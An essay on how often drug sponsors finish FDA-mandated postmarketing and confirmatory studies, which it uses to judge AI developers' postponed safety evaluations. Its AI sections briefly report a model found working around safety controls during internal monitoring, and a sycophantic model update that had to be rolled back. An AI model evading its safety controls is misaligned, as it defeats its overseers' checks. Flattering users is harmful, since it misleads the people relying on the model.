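# Promises to Test Later: What Unfinished Drug Studies Suggest About Postponed AI Safety Evaluations

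## Drug studies and AI tests that come after release

A postmarketing study is research that a drug's maker carries out after the drug has gone on sale. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that decides which drugs companies may sell, often approves a drug while some questions about it remain open, on the understanding that the company will answer them later. Companies that build large AI models now make similar promises. They release a model and say that a safety test, or the write-up of one, will follow after release or with the next version.

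Postponing drug studies and postponing AI tests involve the same exchange. Patients or users get the product early, the company starts earning early, and the public gets a promise of evidence later. The value of that promise depends on how often companies deliver the evidence. Medicine has better records on this because a 1997 law makes drug companies report on their postponed studies every year.

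### How a drug gets to market

A company with a new drug (the sponsor) tests it in animals and then asks the FDA for permission to test it in people. The FDA's *Step 3*, a page for patients, describes the phases of these trials. Phase 1 gives the drug to between 20 and 100 people for several months, mostly to learn what dose the body tolerates. Phase 2 enrolls up to several hundred patients and lasts up to two years. Phase 3, with 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years, tests whether the drug helps and supplies most of the safety data. The sponsor then files a New Drug Application containing everything it knows about the drug. Reviewers have six to ten months to decide on a complete application, according to the FDA's *Step 4*, and inspectors visit trial sites to look for invented or withheld data.

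Research on a drug already on sale is called phase 4, and an older FDA page, *Postmarketing Study Commitments*, uses "phase 4 commitments" for the studies that sponsors owe. These studies exist because earlier trials miss things. According to FDA slides, those trials rarely enroll the very young, the very old, or people with failing kidneys, and they last weeks or months, while patients may take the drug for years. The size of a trial matters most for detecting rare harms. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000. A trial that gives it to 3,000 people has about a 26% chance of finding at least one case, and a single case would look like a coincidence. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the trial would need about 30,000 people.

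Important facts about a drug's safety often emerge only after approval. According to another set of FDA slides, 32% of the 222 new therapeutics that the agency approved between 2001 and 2010 later had a safety event, and the rate was higher for drugs with accelerated approval (a faster route, described below). These events include safety announcements as well as withdrawals, so a drug that had one was not necessarily dangerous.

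### What the sponsor owes

US rules divide the studies that sponsors owe into two kinds. A postmarketing requirement (PMR) is a study that a statute or regulation requires the sponsor to conduct. A postmarketing commitment (PMC) is a study that the sponsor has agreed in writing to conduct but that no law requires. The FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* for fiscal 2024 lists four legal sources of PMRs.

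The largest source of required postmarketing studies is section 505(o)(3) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2007. It lets the FDA order research, without the sponsor's consent, into a known serious risk, signals of one, or a serious risk that the data suggest is possible. The FDA's *Postmarketing Studies and Clinical Trials* (2011) explains that the agency may order a study only if routine reports of side effects will not be enough to assess the risk. It may order a clinical trial, where investigators decide who gets the drug, only if a less burdensome study will not be enough.

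The Pediatric Research Equity Act (PREA) requires studies of certain new drugs in children. It lets sponsors defer these studies, usually because the drug is ready for adults and the FDA wants more safety data before children take it.

Accelerated approval is the source of post-release drug studies that matters most for the comparison with AI. It allows the FDA to approve a drug for a serious disease based on an early measure that is reasonably likely to predict real benefit. This measure is often a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour shrinkage, which stands in for an outcome such as longer life. The sponsor must then run a confirmatory trial to show that the benefit is real, and if the trial fails, the FDA may withdraw the approval. *Presiding Officer’s Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing* (Witten, 2023) sets out these rules in the case of Makena, a drug meant to prevent preterm birth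 whose confirmatory trial failed.

The last source covers drugs that the FDA approves on animal data because testing their efficacy in people would be unethical or impossible. The human study is due only once the drug is used in an emergency. If no emergency occurs, the study can remain undone indefinitely without anyone breaking a promise.

Postmarketing commitments (PMCs) cover most of the remaining studies. A study that counts heart attacks among patients on a drug would normally be a postmarketing requirement (PMR), while a study of how long the drug keeps working would normally be a PMC, because only the first examines a serious risk.

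Both kinds have a timetable that normally gives dates for the final protocol (the study plan), study completion and the final report. Sponsors report progress yearly, or about every six months for confirmatory trials. Each study has one of seven status labels.

| Label | Meaning | How the FDA counts it |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | Nobody has enrolled, and the original start date has not passed | Open, on schedule |
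| Ongoing | The study is keeping to its original schedule or running ahead of it | Open, on schedule |
| Delayed | The study is behind its original schedule | Open, off schedule |
| Terminated | The study ended early, and the FDA has no final report | Open, off schedule |
| Submitted | The study has finished or ended early, and the FDA has the final report | Open, on schedule |
| Fulfilled | The FDA has accepted the report as meeting the obligation | Closed |
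| Released | The FDA has let the sponsor off, because the study is no longer feasible or useful or because of the drug's withdrawal | Closed |

A few of these labels can mislead. "Released" means that a sponsor has been freed from a duty, not that a product has gone on sale. A study counts as on schedule once its report is "submitted," even if the report arrives years late. The FDA judges whether a study is "delayed" against the original dates, even where it has accepted that the sponsor needs more time, except in deferred studies in children, where an extension resets the due date. By these definitions, 489 of 1,636 open PMRs were off schedule at the end of September 2024.

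### How an AI model gets to its users

Developers first pretrain a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, on an enormous amount of text and other data. They then post-train it to be an assistant that follows instructions but refuses some requests. Along the way, they save copies of the model, called checkpoints. They may also keep a "helpful-only" version without the safeguards, because tests reveal little about what a model can do if it refuses the tasks.

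A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could give real help in causing grave harm, such as by building a weapon or breaking into computer systems. The developer defines a threshold in words, runs relevant tests, and judges whether the model meets it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how much the result depends on that judgement. The higher of the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons is met if a model can replace the scarce specialists without whom a well-resourced team could not develop a novel weapon. No exam measures that directly, so experts worked through scenarios with the model and scored its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading specialist). The biologists' median score was 2. In a separate 16-hour exercise, biologists paired with AI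 specialists used the model to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of generalists, and seven of nine participants rated the task impossible without the model. Anthropic concluded that the model falls short of the threshold, citing its weak original ideas and poor strategic judgement, but acknowledged some uncertainty.

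A company may still release a model that crosses a threshold. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the level of hacking ability that the company calls Critical, and OpenAI released it on September 3, 2026, with stronger protections. No one in these accounts plays the role of the FDA's reviewers. Anthropic ran most of its tests in-house, took advice from outside evaluators, and made its own launch decision.

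The public learns about a developer's tests through a system card (or model card), which reports how the developer tested a model and what it found. Before Astra's launch, OpenAI promised to publish details of its testing in a system card on release day, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared that day. Its change log has six entries for the first month, including a correction to health-test scores from a misconfigured run.

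An AI model's release is also less of a single event than a drug's approval. OpenAI first used Astra internally under restrictions. Anthropic released the same underlying model as Fable, for everyone, and as Mythos, with looser safeguards, for vetted customers. Developers who promise to test a model "before release" therefore have to specify which release they mean.

### What an AI developer can postpone

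In the plainest case, a company postpones the test itself. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) described evaluations of emotional dependency on the chatbot as still in development and said the company expected to share more "soon", but gave no date. Skipping a test for a stated reason is different, because readers can dispute the reason but the test cannot become overdue. In the same card, OpenAI said it had not rerun its safety evaluations on the model's "pro" setting, arguing that results from the ordinary setting were a good enough guide.

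A developer can also finish its own tests and leave outside testing until after launch. Anthropic counts outside evaluators' findings among the inputs to its launch decisions, but a finding that arrives after launch comes too late to inform the decision.

A developer may also have run its tests but not yet published the results, as with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, whose model card came out after the model. Until a report appears, outsiders can't tell whether the tests were done.

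Last, a developer can put off defining the threshold, the result that would count as dangerous. This is probably the least visible postponement and the most damaging, because a model cannot fail a test that has no threshold. The drug rules guard against a similar problem by making the final protocol the usual first milestone, so that the sponsor and regulator agree on the study's purpose before it starts.

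### The case for releasing first

There are good reasons to defer studies and tests. A patient with a fatal disease may die before a confirmatory trial ends. If children's studies could not be deferred, either adults would have to wait for a finished drug or children would be given it too soon. A similar argument for early access applies to AI. OpenAI planned to open Astra's advanced hacking skills to a group of testers first and then more widely for defensive work, and defenders have to do without those skills while they wait.

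The other argument is that some questions can't be answered until many people use the product. The FDA's *Step 5* says that complete safety information is impossible to have at the time of approval. Rare side effects support this claim, since a trial can be too small to reveal them. AI developers have had the same experience with sycophancy, a model's habit of flattering users and agreeing with them. In 2025 OpenAI had to roll back a GPT-4o update it had already deployed. When it measured early live traffic for the successor, GPT-5, it found that sycophancy had fallen by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

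This second argument applies less widely than it first appears to. OpenAI's test on a fixed set of messages had already shown GPT-5's main model scoring 0.052 for sycophancy against 0.145 for GPT-4o, a drop of 64%. The later measurement was not of the same thing, but it showed a drop of about the same size. Developers can also use monitoring of their own staff's use to find rare events that supposedly only public use would reveal. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked. Dangerous-capability evaluations mostly need experts, a checkpoint and some weeks of work, not customers, so the main reason to defer them is the value of having the model sooner.

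Pharmaceutical Processing World reported that an expert committee on drug safety recommended postmarketing studies when existing evidence cannot settle a regulatory decision, the research can reduce the uncertainty enough to help, someone will use the results in time, and participants are properly protected. The timing condition is the hardest to meet for AI, because a finding about a model that people no longer use may not inform any decision.

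### Seven questions for any promise

The same questions apply to a drug study and to a deferred evaluation, though the last two matter far more for AI.

- Has the work begun? A trial with patients enrolled, or an evaluation with a written protocol and a team assigned to it, is much better evidence than a stated intention.
- Who gains from delay? If the company already has its sales, a result may have little to add and a lot to take away.
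- Can the deadline move, and who can move it? "Soon" cannot be missed. A date that the company can change by itself is only slightly better.
- What does a miss cost? The answer might be a fine, a lost approval, an awkward news story or nothing.
- Can anyone take the product back? The FDA can withdraw an approval. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers: according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a software vendor's archive page, users lost access to both models on June 12, 2026 after a US export-control directive. Nobody can recall a model whose files the public has downloaded.
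- Which version did the testers use? Anthropic ran some of its biological tests on an earlier, helpful-only checkpoint and disclosed it. Without that disclosure a reader cannot tell whether the results describe the model on sale.
- Does the promise outlive the version? A drug's active ingredient stays the same for as long as the drug is on the market. Anthropic published the system card for Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced its replacement on November 9, ten weeks later. Any test of Fable 5.1 due in the new year would describe a superseded model, unless the promise had said that it carried over.

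## Counting promised drug studies that remain unfinished

Each year the FDA counts the postmarketing studies that sponsors still owe. On September 30, 2024, the end of its fiscal year, 402 sponsors owed 1,636 required studies (PMRs) and 386 voluntary ones (PMCs). The FDA classed 70% of the PMRs and 80% of the PMCs as on schedule.

That is correct by the agency's own definitions, but even specialists have read more into it. The news service of RAPS, the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, reported that companies had submitted 70% of the PMRs on time. But a study can be on schedule for years before it produces anything, and the FDA had a final report for 185 of the 1,636, or 11%. Eglovitch (2025) had written for RAPS a year earlier, in *FDA: Majority of applicants complied*, that most manufacturers "satisfied" their obligations in fiscal 2023.

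### What counts as on schedule

Of the 1,147 on-schedule PMRs, more than half (616) were pending, meaning they had not begun and were not yet due to start. Another 346 were under way and on schedule, and sponsors had submitted reports for the remaining 185. The pending studies are not evidence that sponsors keep their promises, because the sponsors have had little chance to break them.

Excluding the 616 leaves 1,020 PMRs, of which 489 (48%) were off schedule. Also excluding the 185 with reports leaves 835 that sponsors should have been working on, of which 59% were off schedule. The official 30% is correct for the whole list, but it is a poor guide to how often studies go off schedule once they fall due.

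New orders also lower the off-schedule share. The FDA sets about 300 PMRs a year. If it had added 300 on that last day of September, the share would have dropped from 30% to 25% without any more studies being finished. The FDA warns against inferring trends from year-to-year comparisons of on-schedule and off-schedule counts, because the group of open studies keeps changing.

Studies also leave the list, which can make delays look worse or better than they are. The FDA closed 237 PMRs in fiscal 2024, accepting 156 as fulfilled and releasing sponsors from the other 81. Removing fulfilled studies makes the remaining ones look slower as a group, while removing released studies hides unmet promises, however late they were. In 19 of the 81 releases, the FDA replaced the old requirement with a revised one. The replacement presumably has new dates, so a study that was years behind could reappear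 as on time.

The labels also don't show how late a study is. In 2021 the FDA approved Tavneos, a drug for a group of rare autoimmune diseases. Some of the agency's own experts had objected, partly because the manufacturer had supplied limited safety data, so the agency required a further safety study of 300 patients. By autumn 2025 the study had enrolled 21, according to Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*. Liver damage was one of the side effects the study was supposed to examine, and the FDA had meanwhile identified dozens of cases possibly or probably linked to the drug. The FDA gives this study the same label as one that is a month behind.

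### Following the studies from fiscal 2018

A better method is to take every promise from one year and check what happened to each one. This is possible because the FDA groups studies by the year it set them. The oldest group in its 2024 report dates from fiscal 2018 (October 2017 to September 2018), so those studies were six or seven years old when they were counted.

| Status on September 30, 2024 | PMRs from fiscal 2018 | PMCs from fiscal 2018 |
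|---|---|---|
| Fulfilled | 112 (35%) | 69 (69%) |
| Released | 64 (20%) | 13 (13%) |
| Submitted | 19 (6%) | 6 (6%) |
| Ongoing, on schedule | 33 (10%) | 2 (2%) |
| Pending | 13 (4%) | 0 |
| Delayed | 75 (24%) | 10 (10%) |
| Total | 316 | 100 |

Only 35% of the PMRs in this group were fulfilled, although the FDA offers the group as an example of its statement that most PMRs from earlier years were fulfilled. Fulfilled PMRs are the largest single category, but adding the reports that the agency had received but not yet accepted brings the figure to only 41%. The total exceeds half only if it also includes the 64 releases, which are unmet requirements.

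The table shows that after six years or more, sponsors had delivered reports that satisfied the FDA for about one requirement in three (35%), and that about one in four was behind schedule. The remaining 65% were not all broken promises, because 46 of the studies were pending or ongoing within their original timetables. Some of the 112 fulfilled studies, however, may have finished late.

The FDA also reports that 16% of all PMRs set since fiscal 2018 were delayed. That average includes the 252 set in fiscal 2024, of which only two were delayed, because 220 were not yet due to start. Among the more recent PMRs, the delayed share rises with age, from 1% for fiscal 2024 to 7% for 2023, 16% for 2022 and 20% for 2021. The older groups are therefore a better guide to how a new promise will turn out.

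Subtracting the 2018 and later groups from the full list leaves 280 open PMRs that the FDA set before October 2017. Of these, 162 were off schedule, a third of all off-schedule PMRs in the 2024 count.

In the table, sponsors fulfilled 69% of the commitments they had volunteered but only 35% of the studies the law required. The higher rate for commitments probably owes more to the kind of study than to the sponsors' goodwill. A sponsor can decline to offer a commitment it expects to find difficult, but the FDA can impose a requirement regardless. Commitments may also involve less work. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*, an analysis of drugs the FDA approved between 2009 and 2012, found that only 33 of 331 commitments called for a new clinical trial. Promises from AI developers are mostly voluntary too, but that alone is not a reason to expect developers to keep 69%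 of them.

### Who set the date?

The off-schedule rate varies widely among the laws under which the FDA requires studies. The table below shows the rate for all open PMRs and for open PMRs excluding pending ones.

| Legal source | Open PMRs | Off schedule | Pending | Off schedule, leaving out pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studies in children (PREA) | 620 | 252 (41%) | 236 | 66% |
| Safety studies, section 505(o)(3) | 885 | 218 (25%) | 334 | 40% |
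| Accelerated approval | 113 | 19 (17%) | 32 | 23% |
| Approval on animal data | 18 | 0 | 14 | 0% |
| All | 1,636 | 489 (30%) | 616 | 48% |

The zero for drugs approved on animal data means very little, because most of those studies can't start until an emergency occurs. The 41% for children's studies understates the delays, because extensions reset the due date.

Accelerated approval appears to have the best record of the large groups. That could be because its sponsors are more diligent, because progress reports every six months bring closer attention, or because its deadlines are easier. Jerry Avorn, a professor at Harvard Medical School, has objected that whether a study is late depends on the date the company and the agency first negotiated. A sponsor that gets nine years for a five-year trial can waste four of them without the study ever being counted as late.

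His example is Aduhelm, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. The FDA granted it accelerated approval on June 7, 2021, and gave Biogen almost nine years to complete the confirmatory trial. *3,189 Days*, an analysis in the trade publication Pink Sheet, put that at almost double the average for new drugs given accelerated approval since 2016. IBJ's *Does new Alzheimer’s drug work?* put the typical allowance at six years, which is longer than Pink Sheet's average but still well short of Biogen's. The FDA did not explain how it chose the 2030 deadline. It said that Alzheimer's trials take time and that it expected results as soon as feasible.

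There may have been good reasons for a long trial. Pink Sheet suggested that the FDA wanted to follow patients for longer or expected Biogen to have trouble enrolling them. But the original deadline is hard to defend given what followed. A week after the approval, according to Inside Health Policy, the agency's leaders met the company and asked it to commit to moving faster. Pink Sheet's *Biogen Pledges Aduhelm Confirmatory Data By 2026* reported that Biogen then planned to start enrolling in May 2022 and to have data in 2026. Results in 2026 would have been about four years early under the official deadline, but roughly on time or a little late under a deadline of average length, by Pink Sheet's figures. Aduhelm is now defunct, so this compares only two plans, but it shows how much the choice of deadline can affect whether a study counts as early or late.

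One extreme case cannot prove that deadlines under accelerated approval are generally generous, but it does mean that the 17% should not be taken as a measure of effort until someone has compared the deadlines with how long such trials usually need. The record of confirmatory trials therefore needs separate treatment.

### Missing reports and poor records

Most of these statuses start with sponsors' reports to the FDA. In fiscal 2024, the agency expected annual status reports on 750 approved applications. It received 583 on time and 66 late. The other 101, or 13%, did not arrive during the year. The missing share was 18% for biological products and 12% for other drugs.

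If no report arrives, the FDA classifies the study by the latest information it has. A study last known to be ongoing can therefore still be counted as on schedule after work on it has stopped. The 2,022 open studies are spread over 826 applications, or about 2.4 each. If applications with missing reports have the typical number of studies, roughly 250 studies have a status that nobody updated that year. Many of them may be going well, but a sponsor in trouble has an obvious motive to delay its report, so it would be unwise to assume that the studies with missing reports resemble the rest.

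The published figures are also old by the time they appear. When Eglovitch wrote about the FDA's latest report in June 2025, the report's figures were from September 2023.

In 2015, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticized the FDA's data on postmarketing studies. The Inspector General of the US health department reported similar problems in 2016.

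### The studies left over from before 2007

Congress was already worried about unfinished studies in 2007, when it ordered the FDA to review every study open on September 27 of that year. The agency has reviewed the same list annually. FDA's *The Seventeenth Review of the Backlog of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* gives the total as 1,636, including both required and voluntary studies. The number of open PMRs in 2024 was also 1,636, by coincidence.

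Basic facts about the studies were hard to establish in the early reviews. An outside contractor compared each study's recorded status with the dates in the drug's approval letter. Where they conflicted, the contractor went through old reports, correspondence and memos to work out which was right. The FDA's main drug center then had 1,551 studies on its list. The contractor could not determine the status of 39, and another 30 had no status because nobody had entered them in the database. Errors kept turning up for years. In the ninth review, the center found that it had listed 12 studies as fulfilled when it had released the sponsors from them.

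The first review also found that 565 of the 1,551 studies, more than a third, were waiting on the FDA. Their sponsors had submitted final reports, but the agency had not yet closed the files. Anyone who counted every open study as a broken promise would have wrongly blamed companies for these.

By the end of 2024 the FDA had closed 98% of the studies on the list. Sponsors had fulfilled 1,194 of them (73% of the list), and the agency had released sponsors from the other 408 (25%). Another 34 studies were still open more than 17 years after Congress asked about them, and 18 of those were delayed. Closures also slowed over time. The main drug center had closed 1,049 studies by its fourth review, but it closed only 57 between its tenth and its seventeenth.

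The gap between the backlog's 73% and the 35% for fiscal 2018 is some evidence that sponsors eventually finish their studies, since the older studies have had at least ten more years. But the two groups also differ in makeup. The backlog includes commitments, which sponsors fulfill more often. It also excludes every study finished before September 2007, so slow studies are overrepresented. Congress also asked about the backlog every year, which may have helped clear it.

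### What outside researchers have found

Researchers outside the FDA have produced both alarming and reassuring figures. Steven Woloshin of the Dartmouth Institute and colleagues used federal records to follow 614 studies that the agency had mandated in 2009 and 2010. *Many Drug Companies Fail to Conduct Timely Safety Checks on Medicines* (Emery, 2017) reports that they found 20% of the studies had never started and 9% were delayed. The 20% is more worrying because, although a study can have a legitimate reason for never starting, these had been required for more than six years.

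The analysis of commitments from 2009 to 2012 examined whether the results were public. Of the 33 new clinical trials, 27 were subject to public reporting, and the FDA's public records lacked an up-to-date or closed status for 12 of those. According to RAPS, companies had registered 90% of the trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's trial registry. Most were marked there as completed or terminated, and all but one of these had results posted. But 82% of the trials with results missed the deadline for posting them, and only about half of the eligible trials appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

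In July 2026, an article in JAMA Network Open reported a more favorable finding. Sponsors had completed postmarketing studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs that had such obligations at approval, and most of the results were public, according to RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results*. This figure counts drugs, and a drug can have several studies. The 61 drugs with commitments in the earlier analysis had more than five each. Suppose that each drug has five studies, that each study has an independent 37% chance of completion, and that one finished study is enough to count the drug. Then 90% of drugs would pass. If the rule required all five studies to be finished, nine in ten would be a very impressive result. Readers need to know which rule the article used before they can compare its figure with the FDA's count of individual studies.

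John Jenkins, then director of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, also defended the record, calling it an "urban legend" that companies leave most of their commitments undone, according to Citeline's *Post-Marketing Progress*. He has a good case on the pre-2007 list, since sponsors eventually fulfilled nearly three-quarters of it. But later evidence is against his claim that companies were completing the studies in a timely manner. Much of the disagreement arises because one side counts studies that eventually get done and the other counts studies that are late.

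### How to audit a list of promises

The same few steps work for drug studies and for AI evaluations.

1. Choose the group first. Take every promise from a fixed period, including those that have since been closed. This can take some digging: the FDA removes closed studies from its public database after a year, so *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA* relied on archived copies, and its researchers used a freedom-of-information request to fill in missing due dates. An auditor should save a dated copy of the list at the start.
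2. Write down the first deadline and every later change to it. Work out lateness against the first one, and note who agreed to each change and why.
3. Give every promise one of six labels: kept, excused, replaced, overdue, not yet due, or unknown. If the company has gone quiet, the label is "unknown", whatever it said last. If it has delivered and a reviewer has yet to respond, the delay belongs to the reviewer.
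4. Leave out the promises that are not yet due, then calculate what share of the rest the company has kept. Report the excused ones separately.
5. For anything overdue, record how many months have passed and how much work is done. Twenty-one patients out of 300 is far more informative than "delayed".
6. Compare the first deadline with the time that similar work normally takes.
7. Read what the company delivered and check that it answers the original question.

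Suppose an AI developer has promised 12 evaluations. It has published four, dropped one with an explanation, missed the deadline for two, and given no news of another two whose deadlines have passed. The remaining three are not due until next year. If the developer keeps labeling the two without news "in progress", it can report that only two of its 12 evaluations, or 17%, are overdue. An auditor would find that nine evaluations have come due and that the developer has published four of them.

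## Judging confirmatory trials by their start date and lateness

The FDA's figure of 17% off schedule covers only open studies under accelerated approval, so it leaves out every trial that finished late. *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval* (Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome, 2023) compared trials with their original deadlines, whether or not they were still open, and found that 54% were late.

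### Missed deadlines

The researchers studied every use of a drug (an "indication") that received accelerated approval between January 2012 and July 2021. The 140 indications came with 177 trial requirements. Sponsors had a median of 3.5 years to finish, with deadlines ranging from about a month to 14 years. By September 15, 2021, 100 of the trials had finished or come due, and 54 of those were late. Sponsors had also told the FDA that another 14 trials, not yet due, were behind schedule.

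The 54% probably overstates how often sponsors were on time. A trial due in 2024 counted as on time if it finished early but was left out if it was still running. A requirement also counted as on time if the FDA released the sponsor from it before the deadline, so some of the 46 on-time trials may never have produced an answer. Among open requirements alone, which is how the FDA measures lateness, 24 of 101 (24%) were past their deadlines, much closer to the agency's 17%.

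Of the 54 late requirements, 27 closed a median of one year after the deadline. Three ended when the manufacturer withdrew the indication. The other 24 were still open and a median of 1.8 years overdue, so their final delays will be longer.

Of the cancer trials, 39 of 84 were late (46%), compared with 15 of 16 trials for other diseases (93%). Fourteen of those 16 trials were for blood disorders, which had the shortest deadlines (a median of 2.5 years), and one indication could carry up to four requirements, so a handful of drugs may account for most of the second figure. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications*, which covers 1992 to 2018, reports more favorable results. Sponsors had fulfilled 69 of 86 required trials (80%), and the median time from approval to completion was a little over three years. The two findings are compatible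 because sponsors can complete most of their trials but miss the deadlines.

Jerry Avorn objected that a generous deadline can hide a slow trial. *Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents*, which looked at drugs given accelerated approval from 2009 to 2018, offers some support. It found that trials after approval did not run much longer than the pivotal trials that led to approval, and concluded that long reporting deadlines may not be justified. However, it could not account for trouble recruiting patients, which is the sponsors' main defense.

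### The Inspector General's two reviews

In 2022, after the Aduhelm approval, the Inspector General of the US health department (HHS OIG) published *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*. The report covers all 278 applications that the FDA's main drug center had granted accelerated approval since 1992. Of these, 104 still had unfinished trials, and 35 of the 104 (34%) had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four were more than five years late, one of them by nearly 12 years. The 34% is lower than Deshmukh and colleagues' 54% partly because it leaves out trials that finished late.

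The review also estimated that Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programs for older and poorer Americans, spent more than $18 billion between 2018 and 2021 on the 18 drugs behind those 35 applications. Nobody had confirmed the benefit of these drugs. The estimate doesn't measure the cost of lateness, because it covers all four years for any drug whose trial was late in May 2022, including years before the deadline had passed, and because some of the drugs may work.

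The second review, HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025), examined the files of 24 drugs and raised concerns about three: Aduhelm, Makena and eteplirsen, a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. The investigators chose ten of the 24 because people they interviewed were worried about those approvals, and all three came from that ten, so three in 24 is not an estimate of how often approvals go wrong. None of the other 14, which were drawn at random, raised concerns, but a sample that small can't rule out a true rate as high as 19%.

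The FDA approved eteplirsen in 2016 over the objections of its own review team, which thought the drug's effect on the surrogate endpoint was too small. The head of the drug center argued, among other things, that without approval the sponsor would lack the money to continue its research. The confirmatory trial was due in 2021 but was still unfinished eight years after approval. Before that trial was finished, the FDA cited eteplirsen when it approved three similar drugs between 2019 and 2021, and one reviewer who doubted the evidence felt bound by the earlier decisions. In November 2025 the sponsor announced that the confirmatory trial for two of those three drugs had missed its main goal, according to IntuitionLabs' *Accelerated Approval Confirmatory Trial Status 2026* (2026), a vendor's report.

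### Trials that start before approval

A confirmatory trial's start date is informative, and it is available as soon as the trial is promised. Lateness can't help in judging a new promise because no deadline has passed yet.

Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, traced 166 cancer indications that received accelerated approval between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, 102 had converted to full approval, 34 were still open, and sponsors or the FDA had withdrawn the other 30. The main analysis covers the 102 that converted. Conversion took a median of 2.78 years when the confirmatory trial was already under way at approval, and 5.59 years when it was not.

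Some of that gap arises because time is counted from approval, so a trial that began two years earlier finishes two years sooner even if it takes just as long to run. Precision Medicine Online's *With New Authorities, FDA Continuing to Balance Access, Uncertainty* cites a 2023 JAMA study in which trials that started after approval did so a median of 18.5 months later. If cancer drugs are typical, that wait alone would explain a little over half of the gap. An early start is still just as useful to patients, who care how long they will be taking an unconfirmed drug.

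A more serious worry is that the drugs whose trials start early may be better drugs from better-organized companies. Failed drugs offer a way to check this, because if an early start were only a sign of a good drug, there would be no obvious reason for failed drugs with early trials to be withdrawn sooner. Tibau, Scheffer Cliff and colleagues (2025) found in *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* that withdrawn indications left the market after a median of 3.81 years if the trial was under way at approval and 7.31 years if it was not. The 7.31 is rough because only about a dozen withdrawn indications lacked an early trial, but the difference is in the direction we would expect if starting early speeds up the answer.

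There is weaker evidence that drugs with early trials are also better drugs. In the two papers' combined counts, 19 of the 100 resolved indications with an early trial were withdrawn (19%), compared with 12 of the 33 without one (36%). In the withdrawal paper's adjusted analysis, the link lost statistical significance once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

Differences in approval date may also exaggerate the gap. An indication approved in December 2022 could enter the main analysis only if it converted within 20 months, so the analysis includes only the recent approvals that converted quickly. *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* gives a median of 2.3 years for conversions in the last decade of its period, compared with 3.2 years overall, and warns that the shorter figure will change as more of the group converts.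 Early starts have also become more common. IntuitionLabs cites an analysis in which the share of cancer approvals with a trial under way rose from 63% in 1992–2013 to 85% in 2014–2024. The early-start group is therefore likely to contain more of the recent approvals, whose slow cases are missing. An analysis that also followed the open approvals would correct this bias.

Other analyses also found shorter times when the confirmatory trial started early. A 2018 analysis of 93 cancer indications, which Precision Medicine Online also reports, found 3.1 years against 5.5. The FDA's own cancer data showed an advantage of nearly two years, according to Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway*. These analyses cover many of the same drugs, so they are not independent confirmations. The FDA was already acting on the pattern before late 2022, when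 Congress gave it the power to require an early start. In The Cancer Letter (2022), the FDA's Julia Beaver said that the agency advised companies to have the trial well under way, if not fully enrolled, by the time of approval.

### Slow trials and weaker drugs

Tibau and colleagues also compared conversion times between drugs that turned out to be better and worse. They graded most of the drugs on a European scale that combines treatment results, side effects and quality of life.

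| Feature of the cancer indication | Median years to full approval with it | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trial under way at approval | 2.78 | 5.59 |
| Boxed warning (the most serious kind on a US label) at approval | 4.61 | 2.90 |
| Low benefit in the trial behind the approval | 3.81 | 2.37 |
| High benefit in the confirmatory trial | 2.34 | 3.91 |
| Longer survival in the confirmatory trial | 2.15 | 3.70 |
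| Better quality of life in the confirmatory trial | 2.29 | 4.22 |

The best drugs got through fastest. Tibau and colleagues conclude that a delayed trial should be a warning to patients and their doctors.

One reason to expect this is that large effects are easier to detect. A trial that splits patients equally between two treatments and counts deaths needs about 65 deaths to have an 80% chance of detecting a drug that halves the death rate, and about 380 if the drug cuts the rate by a quarter. The weaker drug's trial has to enroll more people or wait longer, even if the sponsor works just as hard. A sponsor who expects a disappointing result also has little reason to hurry. Either way, a long wait suggests a weaker drug, but only the second explanation reflects badly on the company.

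Of the 98 indications with a graded confirmatory trial, 46 (47%) showed high benefit. After 3.4 years, about three-quarters of those 46 had converted, while more than half of the other 52 were still waiting. High-benefit drugs therefore made up at most about three in ten of those still waiting. That is clearly below 47%, but a slow drug still has a fair chance of being a high-benefit one.

The comparison has several weaknesses:

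- All 102 indications eventually won full approval, so "weaker" here means a smaller confirmed benefit. When the researchers added the withdrawn indications and scored them as low benefit, the gap hardly moved (2.34 years against 3.85). The 34 open approvals stayed out of both analyses, and some of the slowest trials are probably among them.
- The researchers looked at one factor at a time. A drug with a high benefit may also have had an early trial, and these figures can't separate the two.
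- They measured time since approval, which is not the same as lateness. Deshmukh and colleagues measured lateness but did not grade the drugs.

A fast confirmatory trial does not guarantee a good result either. Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025) describes an earlier study of four cancer indications that sponsors eventually had to withdraw. The first negative results became public 12 to 113 months after approval, so at least one failing drug had negative results within a year.

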